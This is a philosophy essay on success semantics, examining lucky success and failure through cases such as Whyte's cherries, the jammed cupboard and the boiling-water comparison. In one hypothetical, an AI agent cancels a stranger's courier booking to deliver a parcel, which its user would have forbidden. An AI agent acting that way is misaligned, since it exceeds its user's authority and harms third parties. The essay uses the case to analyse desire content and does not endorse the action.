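There seems to be a better explanation of why a passenger with a correct watch and timetable catches the train than of why the traveller does. Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, uses this kind of contrast to argue against deflationism, the view that truth is not a property that explains anything and that the word "true" is only a device for repeating and generalising claims.

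In his imaginary game show, contestants choose between two boxes and win a million pounds if theirs contains a cheque. Alison believes the cheque is in box X, chooses X and wins. Bryan chooses X for the same reason, but somebody has secretly moved the cheque to box Y, and he gets nothing. Callum also believes the cheque is in X and chooses it after the cheque has been secretly moved to Y, but an eccentric billionaire in the audience loves box X and is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds.

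A deflationist explains Alison's success in two steps. She chose X because she wanted the money and believed that choosing X would get it, and choosing X did get it. This explanation doesn't use the word "true", but it fits Callum equally well. Gamester argues that when something is a coincidence, we can only give two separate explanations. If it is a coincidence that the sun and the moon look the same size from the earth, for example, we can only explain the apparent size of each by its own size and distance. That may be all we can say about Callum, but it doesn't explain why the action Alison expected to work was also the one that worked. Gamester thinks the truth of her beliefs explains this, and that deflationists' own view prevents them from saying so.

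Callum's belief that choosing X would make him rich was true only by luck, because he had inferred it, by good reasoning, from a false belief about where the cheque was. The traveller is lucky in a similar way, but her luck comes earlier. When she sets off, she infers from two false beliefs that the train leaves in half an hour. It does, and from then on her success is as ordinary as Alison's. Gamester observes that Alison's action succeeds for precisely the reasons she thinks it will. In a way the traveller's does too, because she expects to catch the train because half an hour is enough for a twenty-minute walk, though she is right about the half hour only by coincidence.

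Callum is also a harder case for Mellor and Bradley than the traveller was. He presumably believes that he will win nothing unless he chooses X. But the cheque was in Y, so choosing Y would also have made him a millionaire. One of his two conditionals is false, and he gets the money anyway. Mellor and Bradley could say that choosing X did not succeed as a means, since he would have been rich either way, but most people would call it success because he chose X in order to get rich and got rich by choosing it.

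Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, defends deflationism against Gamester. He distinguishes the truth of *what* someone believes from the truth of her *state* of believing it. If Jack fetches water from a bucket, the truth of the proposition that there is water in it explains nothing that the water doesn't. But Jack's state of believing also has a true content, and Wrenn accepts that this helps to explain why he succeeded. The explanation relies on the law that, for any *p*, believing that *p* disposes a person to do things that would ordinarily succeed if *p*, and not otherwise. So people who act on true beliefs ordinarily succeed. Wrenn argues that we need the word "true" to state this only because ordinary language has no direct way of generalising over whole sentences, so deflationists can accept the law. Alison's success is an instance of the law, but Callum's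 strikes us as a coincidence because it isn't, and no other law connects false beliefs with success.

Wrenn's law is close to Ramsey's principle, but a success semanticist must be careful in adopting Wrenn's explanation. If a belief is true because actions based on it would succeed, then saying that they succeed because it is true may seem to explain nothing.

The repair gives the success semanticist a reply, because it takes the truth condition from all the possible actions together. A lump of sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in water, yet it is informative to say that this lump disappeared because it was soluble and not because a child ate it. Similarly, saying that a passenger caught her train because her beliefs were true implies that the same beliefs would have served her in other plans, including plans for her friends, which is not so for the traveller with the fast watch.

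Wrenn's earlier article distinguishes singular success, when one action has its intended outcome, from systematic success, when a family of actions that draw on the same beliefs tends to succeed. In an example that Wrenn adapts from Philip Kitcher, Ophelia has memorised an accurate map of Elsinore and uses it to find her way to the brook, the chapel and the graveyard. A bad map might have taken her to the brook once. According to Wrenn, explaining each arrival separately may not explain why she keeps succeeding, just as explaining why each man is male and each woman is female does not explain the ratio of men to women in a population.

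Systematic success is much better evidence of true belief than a single lucky journey, but the traveller with the misset phone also succeeds systematically. She catches every train, and not by coincidence, because the same phone setting produces both errors. Simon Blackburn's appeal to success that is no accident would not obviously exclude her. Wrenn could point out that her successes depend on one phone, whereas his law covers true beliefs of every kind. That difference is real, but observing her journeys would not reveal it.

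Tracing her beliefs back to the wrong time zone would reveal the mistake. But Wrenn argues that causal history, which some theories use to fix a belief's content, does not explain success. He imagines that lightning destroys the part of Ophelia's brain that holds the map and that an exact duplicate forms there by chance. The duplicate has no history connecting it with Elsinore, yet she finds the graveyard as easily as before. So a theorist who used the phone's history to show that the traveller is wrong would no longer be using success semantics. To show it within that theory, the theorist needs evidence from an action like inviting the friend, and if she never invites him, has to work out what would have happened if she had.

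## Cherries slipped into a handbag: a wish fulfilled unnoticed

The traveller with the fast watch succeeds when she catches the train, because that is what she wants. A success semanticist also has to explain what makes this her desire. Saying that she wants whatever her actions would bring about if her beliefs were true would be circular, because it explains desires by beliefs when success semantics already explains beliefs by desires. In 1991 Whyte tried to break the circle with a small set of "basic" desires, whose content he explained without mentioning beliefs. One of his own counterexamples to this explanation is a desire fulfilled by luck without the person noticing.

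### What ends a desire and what rewards it

Bertrand Russell suggested that a desire is for whatever stops it influencing behaviour. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, recalls Wittgenstein's objection that if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, then on Russell's view he had wanted the punch. Chandler gives the sadder example of an ambition that ends after a lifetime of failure.

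Whyte therefore added a second condition. On his account, a basic desire is for an outcome O if and only if O would

- make the desire go away, and
- do so in a way that reinforces the behaviour that led to O, so that the agent becomes more likely to behave like this when she next has the desire.

In an example from Shojaeenejad, someone hungry late at night finds an open restaurant. The meal ends her hunger, and she is more likely to go there the next time she is hungry at midnight. A disgusting video might also have ended her hunger, but she wouldn't look for another one the following night.

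Fred Dretske had also used reinforcement to explain the content of desires, but he appealed to what had actually rewarded the creature in the past. Whyte requires only that the outcome would reinforce the behaviour if it came about, so a creature that came into existence a moment ago could want food before it had ever eaten.

Some desires seem to persist after they are fulfilled. People often finish a cup of tea and want more. Whyte answers that the desire for the first cup has ended and the desire for a second is a different one. He also accepts that many desires cannot be basic. Chandler mentions the desire to be cremated, whose fulfilment can't reinforce anything because the person is no longer there to repeat what she did.

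### Genuine and imitation cherries

Whyte's two counterexamples concern a desire for cherries, which he regarded as a basic desire. Howard Nye and Meysam Shojaeenejad discuss them in a 2024 article in the journal Dialogue, where they call the person who wants the cherries Prema.

Suppose Prema wants to possess some cherries, and somebody puts a few into her handbag when she isn't looking. Her desire is now fulfilled, but if she never finds out, it will probably persist, and she won't become more likely to repeat anything she did beforehand. So an outcome can fulfil a desire without reinforcing any behaviour.

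Now suppose she wants to eat genuine cherries because she thinks they are healthier. A trader sells her imitations that she can't tell from real ones. She eats them, her desire goes away, and she goes back to the same trader the next week. The imitations have reinforced her behaviour without fulfilling her desire. Shojaeenejad describes a similar case, in which someone sends money to a fraudulent investment service and watches the figures on her screen rise. Her desire for wealth is calmed and she becomes more inclined to send money, while she is getting poorer.

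The cherries in the handbag are a lucky success, because Prema's beliefs played no part in her getting them. The imitations are a failure that looks like success. Whyte's two conditions give the wrong result for both, since they count the imitations as something she wanted but not the cherries in the handbag.

Shaw's article distinguishes two senses in which people may call a desire satisfied. The world may be as the person wanted it to be, or the desire may have ended in the normal way. Someone with an insatiable desire to eat can be eating, and so have what he wants, while the desire continues. Prema is in a similar position until she looks in her bag. If she finds the cherries a week later, when she no longer wants any, they can't end her desire because it has already ended. Shaw thinks it plausible that a desire which ends normally has also been fulfilled. The imitation cherries are an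 exception unless they end Prema's desire abnormally, and Whyte needed to say what was abnormal about it.

### Normal conditions

Whyte repaired the account by saying that a basic desire is for whatever would, under *normal conditions*, end it and reinforce the behaviour. He saw that he could not define normal conditions as those in which reinforcement and fulfilment coincide, because that definition would presuppose what the desire was for. They could not be the usual conditions either. If every trader in Prema's town sold imitations, eating them would be usual, but she would still be making a mistake.

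He proposed instead that conditions are normal if the desire would still go away, and the behaviour would still be reinforced, no matter how much the agent's perception improved. If Prema had a better sense of taste, she would notice that the cherries were imitations, and they would no longer reward her. If she had sharper hearing, she might notice the cherries dropping into her bag, and her desire would go away.

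Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular, because we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what she wants. Nye and Shojaeenejad think the circularity is less obvious, because an improvement could be defined as an increase in the number of states of the world that an agent can tell apart, without reference to her desires.

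They still agree with Hattiangadi's conclusion. If any increase counts, Whyte has to consider what would satisfy Prema if she could perceive individual subatomic particles, which has no bearing on what she wants from a fruit stall. He needs only the increases that help her recognise cherries, and he can't select those without knowing that she wants cherries. A finer palate might also change her desire. She now enjoys cherries of very different acidity, but with a more sensitive tongue she might want only those within a narrow range. That wouldn't show that she had never wanted the others.

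Shojaeenejad's thesis adds a case in which better perception would not help. Someone who wants cherries is paralysed, and an outside force puts cherries in her mouth and works her jaws and throat until she has swallowed them. Her desire has been fulfilled and has gone away, but she did nothing that could be reinforced.

Even if Whyte can select the right improvements, there is a further difficulty. A person can tell two things apart without knowing which is which. If Prema had grown up with imitations, she might taste the difference perfectly well but think the genuine fruit was the fake. Imitations would go on rewarding her however good her palate became. She would lack a true belief about which fruit grows on trees, and Whyte can't appeal to true beliefs at this stage.

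A biological standard avoids some of these problems. Shaw suggests that a desire to eat ends normally when food ends it through the mechanisms of satiation. This excludes Wittgenstein's punch and a pill that erases hunger. But Shaw proposes this standard mainly for appetites, and it would not help with Prema. She prefers genuine cherries because of a belief about health, and imitations with enough sugar and bulk would satisfy her appetite just as well.

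### Starting from the taste

Nye and Shojaeenejad conclude that Prema's desires were never basic, because whether they go away depends on whether she *believes* she has cherries. They propose starting with what they call sensory inclinations, such as the urges that accompany itches and thirst, or the liking for a taste. These are directed at states of the agent herself. If she is inclined to experience a cherry-like taste, the taste ends the inclination and reinforces whatever led to the taste, even if she has no belief about what she is tasting. An infant or a vole could have the same inclination.

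The imitations are then no longer a counterexample, because they do provide the taste. An adult who thinks she craves genuine cherries may even discover, from how well the imitations satisfy her, that she craved the taste. The handbag is no longer a counterexample either, since nobody tastes cherries at the bottom of a bag. Shojaeenejad's thesis can also answer the case of the paralysed eater, because the taste still *tends* to reinforce any behaviour that leads to it, although no behaviour did in her case. If she had started the feeding by pressing a button, she would be more likely to press it again.

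From this foundation, Nye and Shojaeenejad build up to beliefs about the world in steps:

1. Reinforcement fixes what the sensory inclinations are for.
2. "Level 1" representations combine with these inclinations to cause behaviour. Their content is the condition under which the behaviour would fulfil the inclinations.
3. "Level 2" motivations combine with level 1 representations. Their content is the outcome that the behaviour would bring about if those representations were correct.
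4. "Level 2" representations get their content from the motivations of both levels, and so on upwards.

For example, a level 1 representation might be that a small, round, red thing is within reach, or that things that look like this taste like cherries. Such representations can be false. The thing may be a hallucination, a cherry tomato or a painted stone, and then reaching for it and biting it will not give her the taste of cherries. So even at level 1 the agent represents something outside herself.

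The steps also suggest an answer to Chandler, who objected that nobody can apply Ramsey's principle while knowing only a few of an agent's desires. At level 1, the principle has to cover only the sensory inclinations. But this answer works only if each state stays at one level. If we consider only the hiker's thirst, her belief about her flask is that it holds something drinkable. If the same state is about water at level 2, then either it has two contents or the content assigned at level 1 was only provisional.

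The content that this foundation supplies is also thin. Nye and Shojaeenejad imagine an agent's brain kept alive in a vat and connected to a program that answers each of the brain's commands with the sensations the agent's body would have provided. They accept that features of the program would then make the brain's level 1 representations correct or incorrect. For the same reason, nothing at level 1 distinguishes genuine cherries from perfect imitations. To represent that difference, an agent needs representations of what causes what, such as whether two similar experiences have similar causes. They leave for another occasion exactly how success semantics should account for these causal representations.

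That missing step matters a great deal for an AI agent. Suppose an agent has to get a parcel delivered, and its counterpart of a sensory inclination is a state that ends when the message "delivered" comes back. (Whether anything in such an agent corresponds to reinforcement depends on how it was trained.) If the parcel arrives but the message gets lost, the agent keeps contacting the courier, as Prema goes on wanting the cherries she already has. If the courier's server sends the message while the parcel is still in a depot, the agent stops, as Prema does after eating imitations. At level 1 the agent's states would be about which requests bring back which messages, much as the brain in the vat has states about its program. They would be about the parcel only if the agent could also represent the difference between a message caused by a delivery and one caused by an error. One sign of this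 would be that the agent sometimes asks the recipient whether the parcel has come, even after receiving the message.

### Wanting it to happen in a certain way

The handbag case was a problem because Whyte assumed that a desire to possess cherries is fulfilled however the cherries arrive. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) reject this assumption in *Getting what you want* and list Whyte's 1991 article among the works that make it. They argue that a person can want something even if some ways of getting it would not fulfil the desire.

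Their main example is Millie, who is eating a biscuit and says that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the fridge is spoiled, and she leaves it there. Grant and Phillips-Brown reason as follows:

1. If Millie had a desire that was fulfilled in exactly the cases in which she drinks milk, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would lead to her drinking milk.
2. She does want to drink milk.
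3. She is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes it is the only milk she can get.

So Millie wants to drink milk, but none of her desires is fulfilled in exactly the cases where she drinks milk. The desire behind her words is more specific, perhaps to drink fresh milk.

Someone might reply that what Millie said was a convenient falsehood. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take this back if someone presses her, whereas Millie doesn't have to take anything back when she explains that she wants fresh milk.

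A more serious objection is that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but that another desire, such as not wanting to be sick, holds her back. They answer with the case of Trina, who wants a tree planted in her garden by the evening to hide a neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees she can get are bonsais. A bonsai would cost her nothing and get in nobody's way, and somebody else would plant it. Trina is indifferent to it, so no competing desire explains why she does nothing. This seems a good answer. It also shows that the extra specificity can come from her purpose in wanting a tree, which a bonsai wouldn't serve.

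The same test can be applied to causal routes, the ways a thing reaches the person who wants it, as well as to things that differ in kind, like milk and trees. If Prema wants cherries in order to eat them, she would not pay for a service that hides cherries in her handbag and never tells her. Her desire is then for cherries that she knows about, so the cherries in her bag have not fulfilled it. The test also gives the right answer about the trader, because Prema would not eat imitations if she knew what they were, and we don't have to suppose that she could taste the difference. Whyte could not have used this test for his basic desires, though, because it depends on what Prema believes about each option.

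Some desires can't be fulfilled by a deviant route. A woman who wants to beat her brother at chess doesn't get what she wants if he loses on purpose, and she wouldn't bribe him to do so. But the gunman whose shot startled the boars might happily have paid someone to startle them, and the traveller with the fast watch is content once she is on the train. Neither cares about the route, so luck can fulfil their desires.

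If a success semanticist added to every desire the condition that it not be fulfilled by luck, that would misdescribe the traveller, whose desire included no such condition. It would also be circular, because if fulfilment required the outcome to depend on true beliefs in the right way, it could no longer explain what it is for a belief to be true.

An AI agent often receives its goal in a sentence that names no route, such as "Get this parcel to the Leeds office by Friday." Suppose the parcel arrives on Thursday in one of these ways:

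- The agent books a courier, who delivers it.
- All the vans are full, so the agent cancels a stranger's booking and takes the place.
- The agent gets the street number wrong, and the neighbour who receives the parcel carries it over to the office.

The sentence the user wrote is true each time. She wants something narrower than that, because she would have refused to let the agent cancel a stranger's booking if someone had asked her beforehand. But she wouldn't mind the neighbour's help. For a theory of content, her desire therefore excludes the wrong success. Cancelling the booking worked because the agent had the right information about the vans, the booking and the address, so that success is good evidence of what the agent's states represent. The neighbour's delivery, which her desire allows, is much poorer evidence.

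The agent's goal may differ from the user's, and Trina's case suggests how its engineers could investigate the agent's goal. They would need an option that makes the sentence true but defeats its purpose, and that the agent has no other reason to reject. For example, they could tell copies of the agent that the staff have moved out of the Leeds office, that the empty building is still called by that name, and that it is the only address available. If the copies did not send the parcel there, the agent's goal would seem to include someone receiving it. Refusing to cancel a stranger's booking would be less informative, because the agent might have a separate goal of not harming other people.

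But how to interpret even a clear result would depend on what the agent takes the option to be. The copies have read a line that means, to the engineers, that the building is empty. If the line doesn't have that content for the agent, its refusal doesn't show that it cares whether anybody receives the parcel. The engineers would have to know that the agent's states are about buildings and people before concluding that its goal excludes some ways of delivering a parcel.

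## The jammed cupboard: failure from true beliefs

A man wants some cookies and correctly believes that they are in the kitchen cupboard. He is also right about the way to the kitchen, but damp has swollen the cupboard door shut and he can't get them. In Nanay's version, the door is locked. Both cases illustrate an objection that the philosopher Robert Brandom raised in 1994 against Whyte's version of Ramsey's principle. Brandom argued that an obstacle the agent doesn't know about can defeat an action based only on true beliefs. If true beliefs guarantee success, anybody who fails must have a false belief, but this man, like the owner of the leaking flask, doesn't seem to have one.

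This man fails even though his beliefs are true, which is the reverse of what happened to the traveller with the fast watch. Even on a dry day, when he would have got the cookies, his success would have depended partly on the state of the wood, which he had never thought about. If every success depends on conditions like this, it is hard to say which of them his belief is about and which are only good luck.

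### A belief that nothing is in the way

Whyte answered that the man also believed that nothing would prevent him from getting the cookies. The door made this no-impediments belief false, so the case doesn't refute the principle. Shojaeenejad applies the same answer to someone who goes home to work on a laptop, not knowing that an electrical shock has broken it. On Whyte's account, she falsely believes that nothing will stop her from working, although she seems merely ignorant of the damage.

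Whyte attributed this belief to the man because people don't set out to do what they think they will be prevented from doing. Nanay replies that this shows only that the man doesn't believe there is an obstacle, not that he believes there is none. He may have no opinion about it. Dokic and Engel make the same point about a glass glued to a table. Someone who tries to lift it evidently doesn't think it is glued down, but he need not have considered glue and ruled it out.

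People also act when they are far from sure they will succeed. If the man knew that the door often stuck, he might pull at it anyway, believing only that he had a chance. As Nanay observes, that belief can be true even if the action fails, and then again no false belief explains the failure.

The man's surprise when the door doesn't move might only mean that the discovery fits badly with what he already believes about kitchens. A defender might take it as evidence that he expected the door to open. But he would also be surprised to find a hedgehog among the plates, and he need not have believed beforehand that there was none.

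Whyte could instead define the extra belief as whatever belief would guarantee success if it and the man's other beliefs were true. Brandom and Nanay object that the principle then becomes trivial. The man believes that the cookies are in the cupboard, and the extra belief could be that if they are there, pulling the door will get him cookies. If both beliefs are true and he pulls the door, he gets cookies. But the same is true if he believes instead that Oslo is the capital of Norway, and that if it is, pulling the door will get him cookies. The guarantee comes from logic alone and would hold whatever the first belief was about, so we can't use it to work out what that belief is about.

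### Whyte's reply to Brandom

In 1997 Whyte replied that each action has its own no-impediments belief. Shojaeenejad summarizes it as the belief that if my other beliefs are true and I do this, I will get that. This deals with a difficulty that Brandom and Hattiangadi raised for the view that everything a person does depends on a single belief that nothing is in the way. By Whyte's own method, the truth condition of that single belief would be whatever all the person's successes had in common. Opening a cupboard, catching a bus and telling a joke have so little in common that the single belief could not imply anything about a door.

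Nanay thinks the reply rests on a misinterpretation of Brandom. González de Prado Salas agrees about one passage. In it, Whyte seems to think Brandom is asking whether the mere existence of a person's beliefs is enough for success, when Brandom was asking about what the person believes. But González de Prado Salas defends Whyte against the charge of triviality, arguing that even if the principle is trivially true of each action on its own, we may still learn what a belief is about by comparing several actions based on it.

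A short logical argument supports him. Let *b* be the content of the man's belief and *S* the condition under which a given action based on it would succeed, leaving his other beliefs aside. He also has Whyte's conditional belief that if *b*, then *S*. Both beliefs are true exactly when *b* and *S* both hold, so their truth guarantees success whatever *b* is, even if it is about Oslo. But a truth condition has to be the *weakest* condition that guarantees success. "*b* and *S*" must therefore be no stronger than *S*, which means that *S* must imply *b* for every action based on the belief. The belief about Oslo fails this test, because the man could get cookies whatever the capital of Norway was. The belief that the cookies are in the cupboard passes, at least when he is trying to get them out of it.

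Once Whyte has added the conditional beliefs, true belief guarantees success automatically, and only the converse claim, that success requires true belief, still constrains what a belief is about. Lucky successes are exceptions to that claim, so Whyte's defence against the jammed cupboard makes his theory more vulnerable to cases like the traveller's.

### Dokic and Engel's analogy with knowledge

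John Perry thought it unrealistic that people have beliefs about everything their success depends on. Someone who reached for a glass of water where gravity was very weak might throw the water in his own face. If a false belief about gravity has to explain that failure, then everyone who drinks successfully on earth must have a true belief about gravity. Perry preferred to weaken the principle, so that true beliefs guarantee success only in normal circumstances, which the agent need not know about.

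Dokic and Engel think Ramsey would not have been impressed. If a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees success, and normal gravity helps guarantee success, then normal gravity belongs in the truth condition. But they concede that this reply isn't enough, because a thirsty person's belief doesn't seem to be about gravity. They want to keep the unrestricted principle without attributing absurd beliefs to people.

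Their solution starts from an analogy with knowledge. A woman looks out of the window and sees that it is raining. If her eyes were faulty, or if she were dreaming, she would not know this. A principle of *epistemic closure* connects the two:

- If someone knows that *p*, and *q* implies that she does not, then she knows that *q* is not the case.

On a temporal reading, she must first establish independently that her eyes are working and that she is awake. She could hardly do this without relying on other perceptions, which raise the same questions, so she could never know anything by looking. Some philosophers respond that she only needs to rule out the possibilities relevant to her situation. In J. L. Austin's example, whether someone knows that a bird is a goldfinch may depend on whether similar birds live nearby.

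Dokic and Engel prefer a logical reading, which they take from some remarks by Michael Williams. Seeing the rain puts the woman in a position to know both that it is raining and that her eyes are working. She doesn't have to check her eyes first. She probably won't think about them at all, so her knowledge that they are working is only *implicit*, meaning that if she did form that belief, her experience of looking out of the window would justify it. The justification may be indirect. For example, she can infer from the fact that it is raining that nobody is faking the rain.

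They then apply the same idea to action, in a principle of *pragmatic closure*:

- If someone is intentionally doing *p*, and *q* implies that she is not, then she at least implicitly knows that *q* is not the case.

"Doing *p*" here includes succeeding. The principle doesn't require her to remove every possible obstacle, a requirement that would keep her from ever starting. On the logical reading, she doesn't have to look for obstacles in advance either. If she lifts a glass, lifting it puts her in a position to know that it was not glued to the table.

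Dokic and Engel explain how this is possible by describing the experience of acting. Perception keeps track of where the glass is and how her hand is moving, and guides her hand without her forming beliefs about it. They also hold that people perceive what things allow them to do, for example that a glass can be lifted. They reject the view that all anybody does is try, and that the rest depends on the world. On their view, successfully lifting a glass differs from merely trying to in more than the result, so the experience of lifting it can give her knowledge about the glass.

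If this is right, the drinker on earth doesn't need a belief about gravity, as long as she could justifiably form one. Shojaeenejad doubts both closure principles. A woman seems to know that she has hands without knowing that she isn't a brain in a vat, which might have no hands. Similarly, lifting a glass seems a poor way to find out that one isn't dreaming of lifting it.

### What luck does to the knowledge gained by acting

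Pragmatic closure applies only to what people do intentionally. For Dokic and Engel, acting intentionally requires beliefs that amount to knowledge or at least have good grounds. They do not apply this standard to lucky successes, but it has consequences for such cases.

Suppose a woman dreams that there are cookies in the cupboard, believes the dream, opens the door and finds some. Her belief was true, but she had no good grounds for it. By Dokic and Engel's standard, then, she did not get the cookies intentionally, and pragmatic closure gives her no knowledge about obstacles. She knows the door is open only because she can see it.

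It is hard to say why she is worse off than a man who saw somebody put the cookies there. He had never thought about whether the door was jammed, and opening it gives him his grounds for believing that it isn't. Why can't the dreamer get grounds for her belief about the cookies in the same way? Dokic and Engel could answer that a belief needs grounds beforehand if it makes someone act, but can get them from the action if it stays implicit. This would exclude the dreamer but not the man, and it seems a reasonable place to draw the line.

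But the standard still allows some kinds of luck. Suppose the door had been jammed all week and dried out ten minutes before the man arrived. He was lucky that the obstacle had gone away, but his belief wasn't true by luck, as the dreamer's was. He took the cookies intentionally, and he could tell from the way the door moved that it wasn't jammed. It seems right for a theory of content to count his success too, because his belief about where the cookies were contributed to it in the usual way.

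All these judgements rely on knowing what the agents believe, so they raise the same difficulty as Davidson's climber. Someone who wants to explain content by success can't begin by selecting the successes that were intentional or based on knowledge, because intentions and knowledge already have content.

Dokic and Engel write that their defence of Ramsey's principle doesn't commit them to a naturalistic account of content, although it may be compatible with one. They think their best argument is a "transcendental" one, meaning that the principle states a necessary condition of intentional action. They also think that agents are normally adapted to their environment, and that this shows in how agents learn about the conditions of their own success by acting. This may well be true of creatures that have beliefs, knowledge and intentions, but it doesn't tell us how to find out whether an unfamiliar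 creature or machine has them.

Suppose we grant that an AI agent can act intentionally, and that it books a courier to take a parcel to an office. The man at the cupboard feels the door give way, but the agent only receives a message that its booking has gone through. The message might justify a belief that the booking service was running, but not one about whether the office door was jammed when the courier arrived. So by the standard of pragmatic closure, the agent could book the courier intentionally without *delivering the parcel* intentionally, even if the parcel arrived. To deliver the parcel intentionally, it would need feedback that depended on the delivery, such as a photograph of the parcel on the reception desk.

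### The missing false belief

González de Prado Salas has a simpler objection to the appeal to implicit knowledge. Pragmatic closure covers only actions that succeed, and the man at the cupboard fails. Pragmatic closure therefore doesn't give him an implicit belief that the door isn't jammed, which is the false belief needed to defend Ramsey's principle. If he formed a belief from his experience at the cupboard, it would be the true belief that something was holding the door shut.

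Dokic and Engel might say that they meant only to show that success is guaranteed when an agent has all the relevant beliefs or could justifiably form them. González de Prado Salas seems right to answer that people who fail through ignorance would then have no false beliefs, so they would still be counterexamples. Dokic and Engel have an answer for Perry, who wondered how a successful drinker could have so many true beliefs, but they haven't answered Brandom's objection that someone who fails may have no false beliefs.

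Their idea that people perceive what things allow them to do is more useful here, because perceptions can be mistaken. If the swollen door looks to the man as if it will open, he has a false representation, even though he has never thought about damp. But this covers only some failures. As Shojaeenejad points out, the location of a shop doesn't look as if going there will get you bread.

There is also a gap between such perceptions and ordinary beliefs. If the man perceives that he can open this door now, his perception is correct, more or less by definition, if and only if he would succeed. González de Prado Salas accepts that we could use success to identify the content of such representations. But he doesn't see how this would give us the content of a belief about how things are, such as the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard.

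### Pasta, a thermometer and a wizard

González de Prado Salas argues that even if success semantics could show that people somehow represent the absence of every possible obstacle, it still couldn't determine what any one belief is about. Whyte's method of comparing the actions based on a belief works when there are only a few collateral beliefs, but here there would be one for each of indefinitely many possible obstacles.

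In his example, someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. She can use the water to cook fresh pasta, or to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. The two actions depend on different things:

| Condition | Cooking the pasta | Calibrating the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| The water is boiling | needed | needed |
| The pasta is not rotten | needed | not needed |
| There is little salt in the water | not needed | needed |
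| The air pressure is not extremely low | needed | needed |
| Nobody knocks the pot over | needed | needed |

Comparing the actions eliminates the pasta and the salt from her belief's truth condition. Seawater boils at about 100.5°C, which is fine for cooking but not for calibrating. If she did nothing else with her belief, its truth condition would still include a pot that stays upright and normal air pressure, because water boils at a much lower temperature when the pressure is very low.

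A third action, betting a friend that the water is boiling, might help, because she can win the bet at any pressure, even if somebody knocks the pot over afterwards. But a bet depends on the friend's honesty, and it isolates the boiling only because both of them already understand the word "boiling". González de Prado Salas thinks that, however many actions we compare, there could always be another obstacle that affects them all. As a last resort, he imagines a wizard whose spell thwarts exactly the actions she is disposed to base on this belief.

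The wizard matters, however far-fetched, because anyone who uses success conditions to define what a belief is about has to say why the wizard's absence isn't part of the definition. Saying that only normal circumstances count would bring back Perry's weaker principle and the task of explaining "normal" without mentioning content. González de Prado Salas adds that we can't explain "normal" as "similar to the way things actually are", because obstacles sometimes do occur, as the damp does in the case of the jammed door.

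The problem is more pressing for animals and small children, who do only a few things with any one belief, but it also affects competent adults. An eleventh-century carpenter could hardly have conceived of doing anything with a chair without gravity, so everything he would have done because of a belief about a chair depended on gravity. Yet he could have a belief that was just about the chair. Including actions that he was *not* disposed to perform, such as moving the chair about in an orbiting workshop, would require us to decide what his belief would lead him to do there, and different decisions would give the belief different contents.

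Brandom suggested instead that we subtract from the truth condition of the carpenter's belief about the chair anything that actions based on his other beliefs also need. This would remove gravity, since nearly everything he does needs it. González de Prado Salas replies that this may leave some obstacles in, because they might affect only the actions based on this one belief. It would also remove conditions that ought to stay. The person with the pasta, for instance, believes that the pot is full of water, and carries it carefully to avoid spilling any. Both that action and cooking the pasta need water in the pot, so if we subtracted the shared condition, her belief that the water is boiling would no longer be about water.

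Luck causes a further problem for the method of comparison, one that González de Prado Salas does not discuss. Pasta also cooks in water a few degrees below boiling, though more slowly, so the cook still succeeds if she wrongly thinks that water at 95°C is boiling. The pasta therefore doesn't strictly need boiling water, and a comparison that keeps only what both actions need would eliminate the boiling along with the salt.

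The repair offered for the traveller, which considers all the possible actions together, helps at first. The thermometer does need boiling water, so the two actions will both succeed only if the water is boiling. But they will also both succeed only if the pasta is fresh and the water has little salt in it. We could exclude these irrelevant conditions by counting only what every action needs, but then one lucky success can exclude the right condition too. Counting whatever at least one action needs keeps the right condition, along with all the irrelevant ones. The solution to lucky success therefore conflicts with the solution to background conditions. Counting what most of the actions need wouldn't obviously help, because most of them also need the pot to stay upright.

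An AI agent's actions often all share some conditions for success, because they go through the same few programs. Suppose the text an agent works from includes the line "The office closes at 17:00", and every action it could take because of this line goes through one booking service. Comparing those actions would then give the line the content that the office closes at 17:00 and the booking service is running. The agent's engineers could try to remove the service from the content by giving copies of the agent a telephone as another way to act on the line.

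If the copies already know how to use a telephone, then the agent was already disposed to make calls, and the service is no longer a shared condition. If the engineers have to train the copies first, they must choose which uses of the line to reward. They might reward calls to the reception desk before 17:00, to the night porter after the office has closed, or to people who have nothing to do with the office. Each kind of call would succeed under different conditions, so the engineers' choice would affect what the line seemed to be about. To choose well, they would need to know what the line was about before the training.

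## The sperm cell and the hunting bird: how often success must occur

The man at the jammed cupboard would have got his cookies on most days, but a sperm cell almost always fails. Men release many millions of sperm at a time, and usually one or none fertilises an egg. Fertilising eggs is still what sperm cells are for. If something can have a purpose it so rarely fulfils, perhaps a representation can have content even if it fails just as often.

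### A purpose that almost always fails

The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases her theory of content on purposes like the sperm cell's, which she calls proper functions. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines them by their history. Roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of features they share with it, and if it exists because they did F. Men produce sperm cells today because earlier sperm cells, built by the same genes, reached an egg and passed those genes on.

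This definition sets no minimum rate of success. Millikan notes that a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate, and a typical distraction display may fail to distract the predator. She contrasts her view with that of Larry Wright, who defined goal-directed behaviour partly by its tendency to bring about the goal. She thinks any threshold for the strength of that tendency would be arbitrary, and for a sperm cell it is hard to speak of a tendency at all.

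Some of the ancestors' successes must have been accidents, so a function based on history might seem to rest partly on luck. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, addresses this by requiring a correlation between the trait and its effect, which means comparing cases with the trait to cases without it. Suppose a bird pretends to have a broken wing to lure foxes away from its nest, and the chicks survive a fox's visit in 3 nests out of 100 when the parent does this and in 2 out of 100 when it doesn't. The display then saves about one nest in a hundred, which could be enough to spread it over many generations. If the chicks survived in 3 nests out of 100 either way, survivals after a display would be just as common, but they would not give the display a function.

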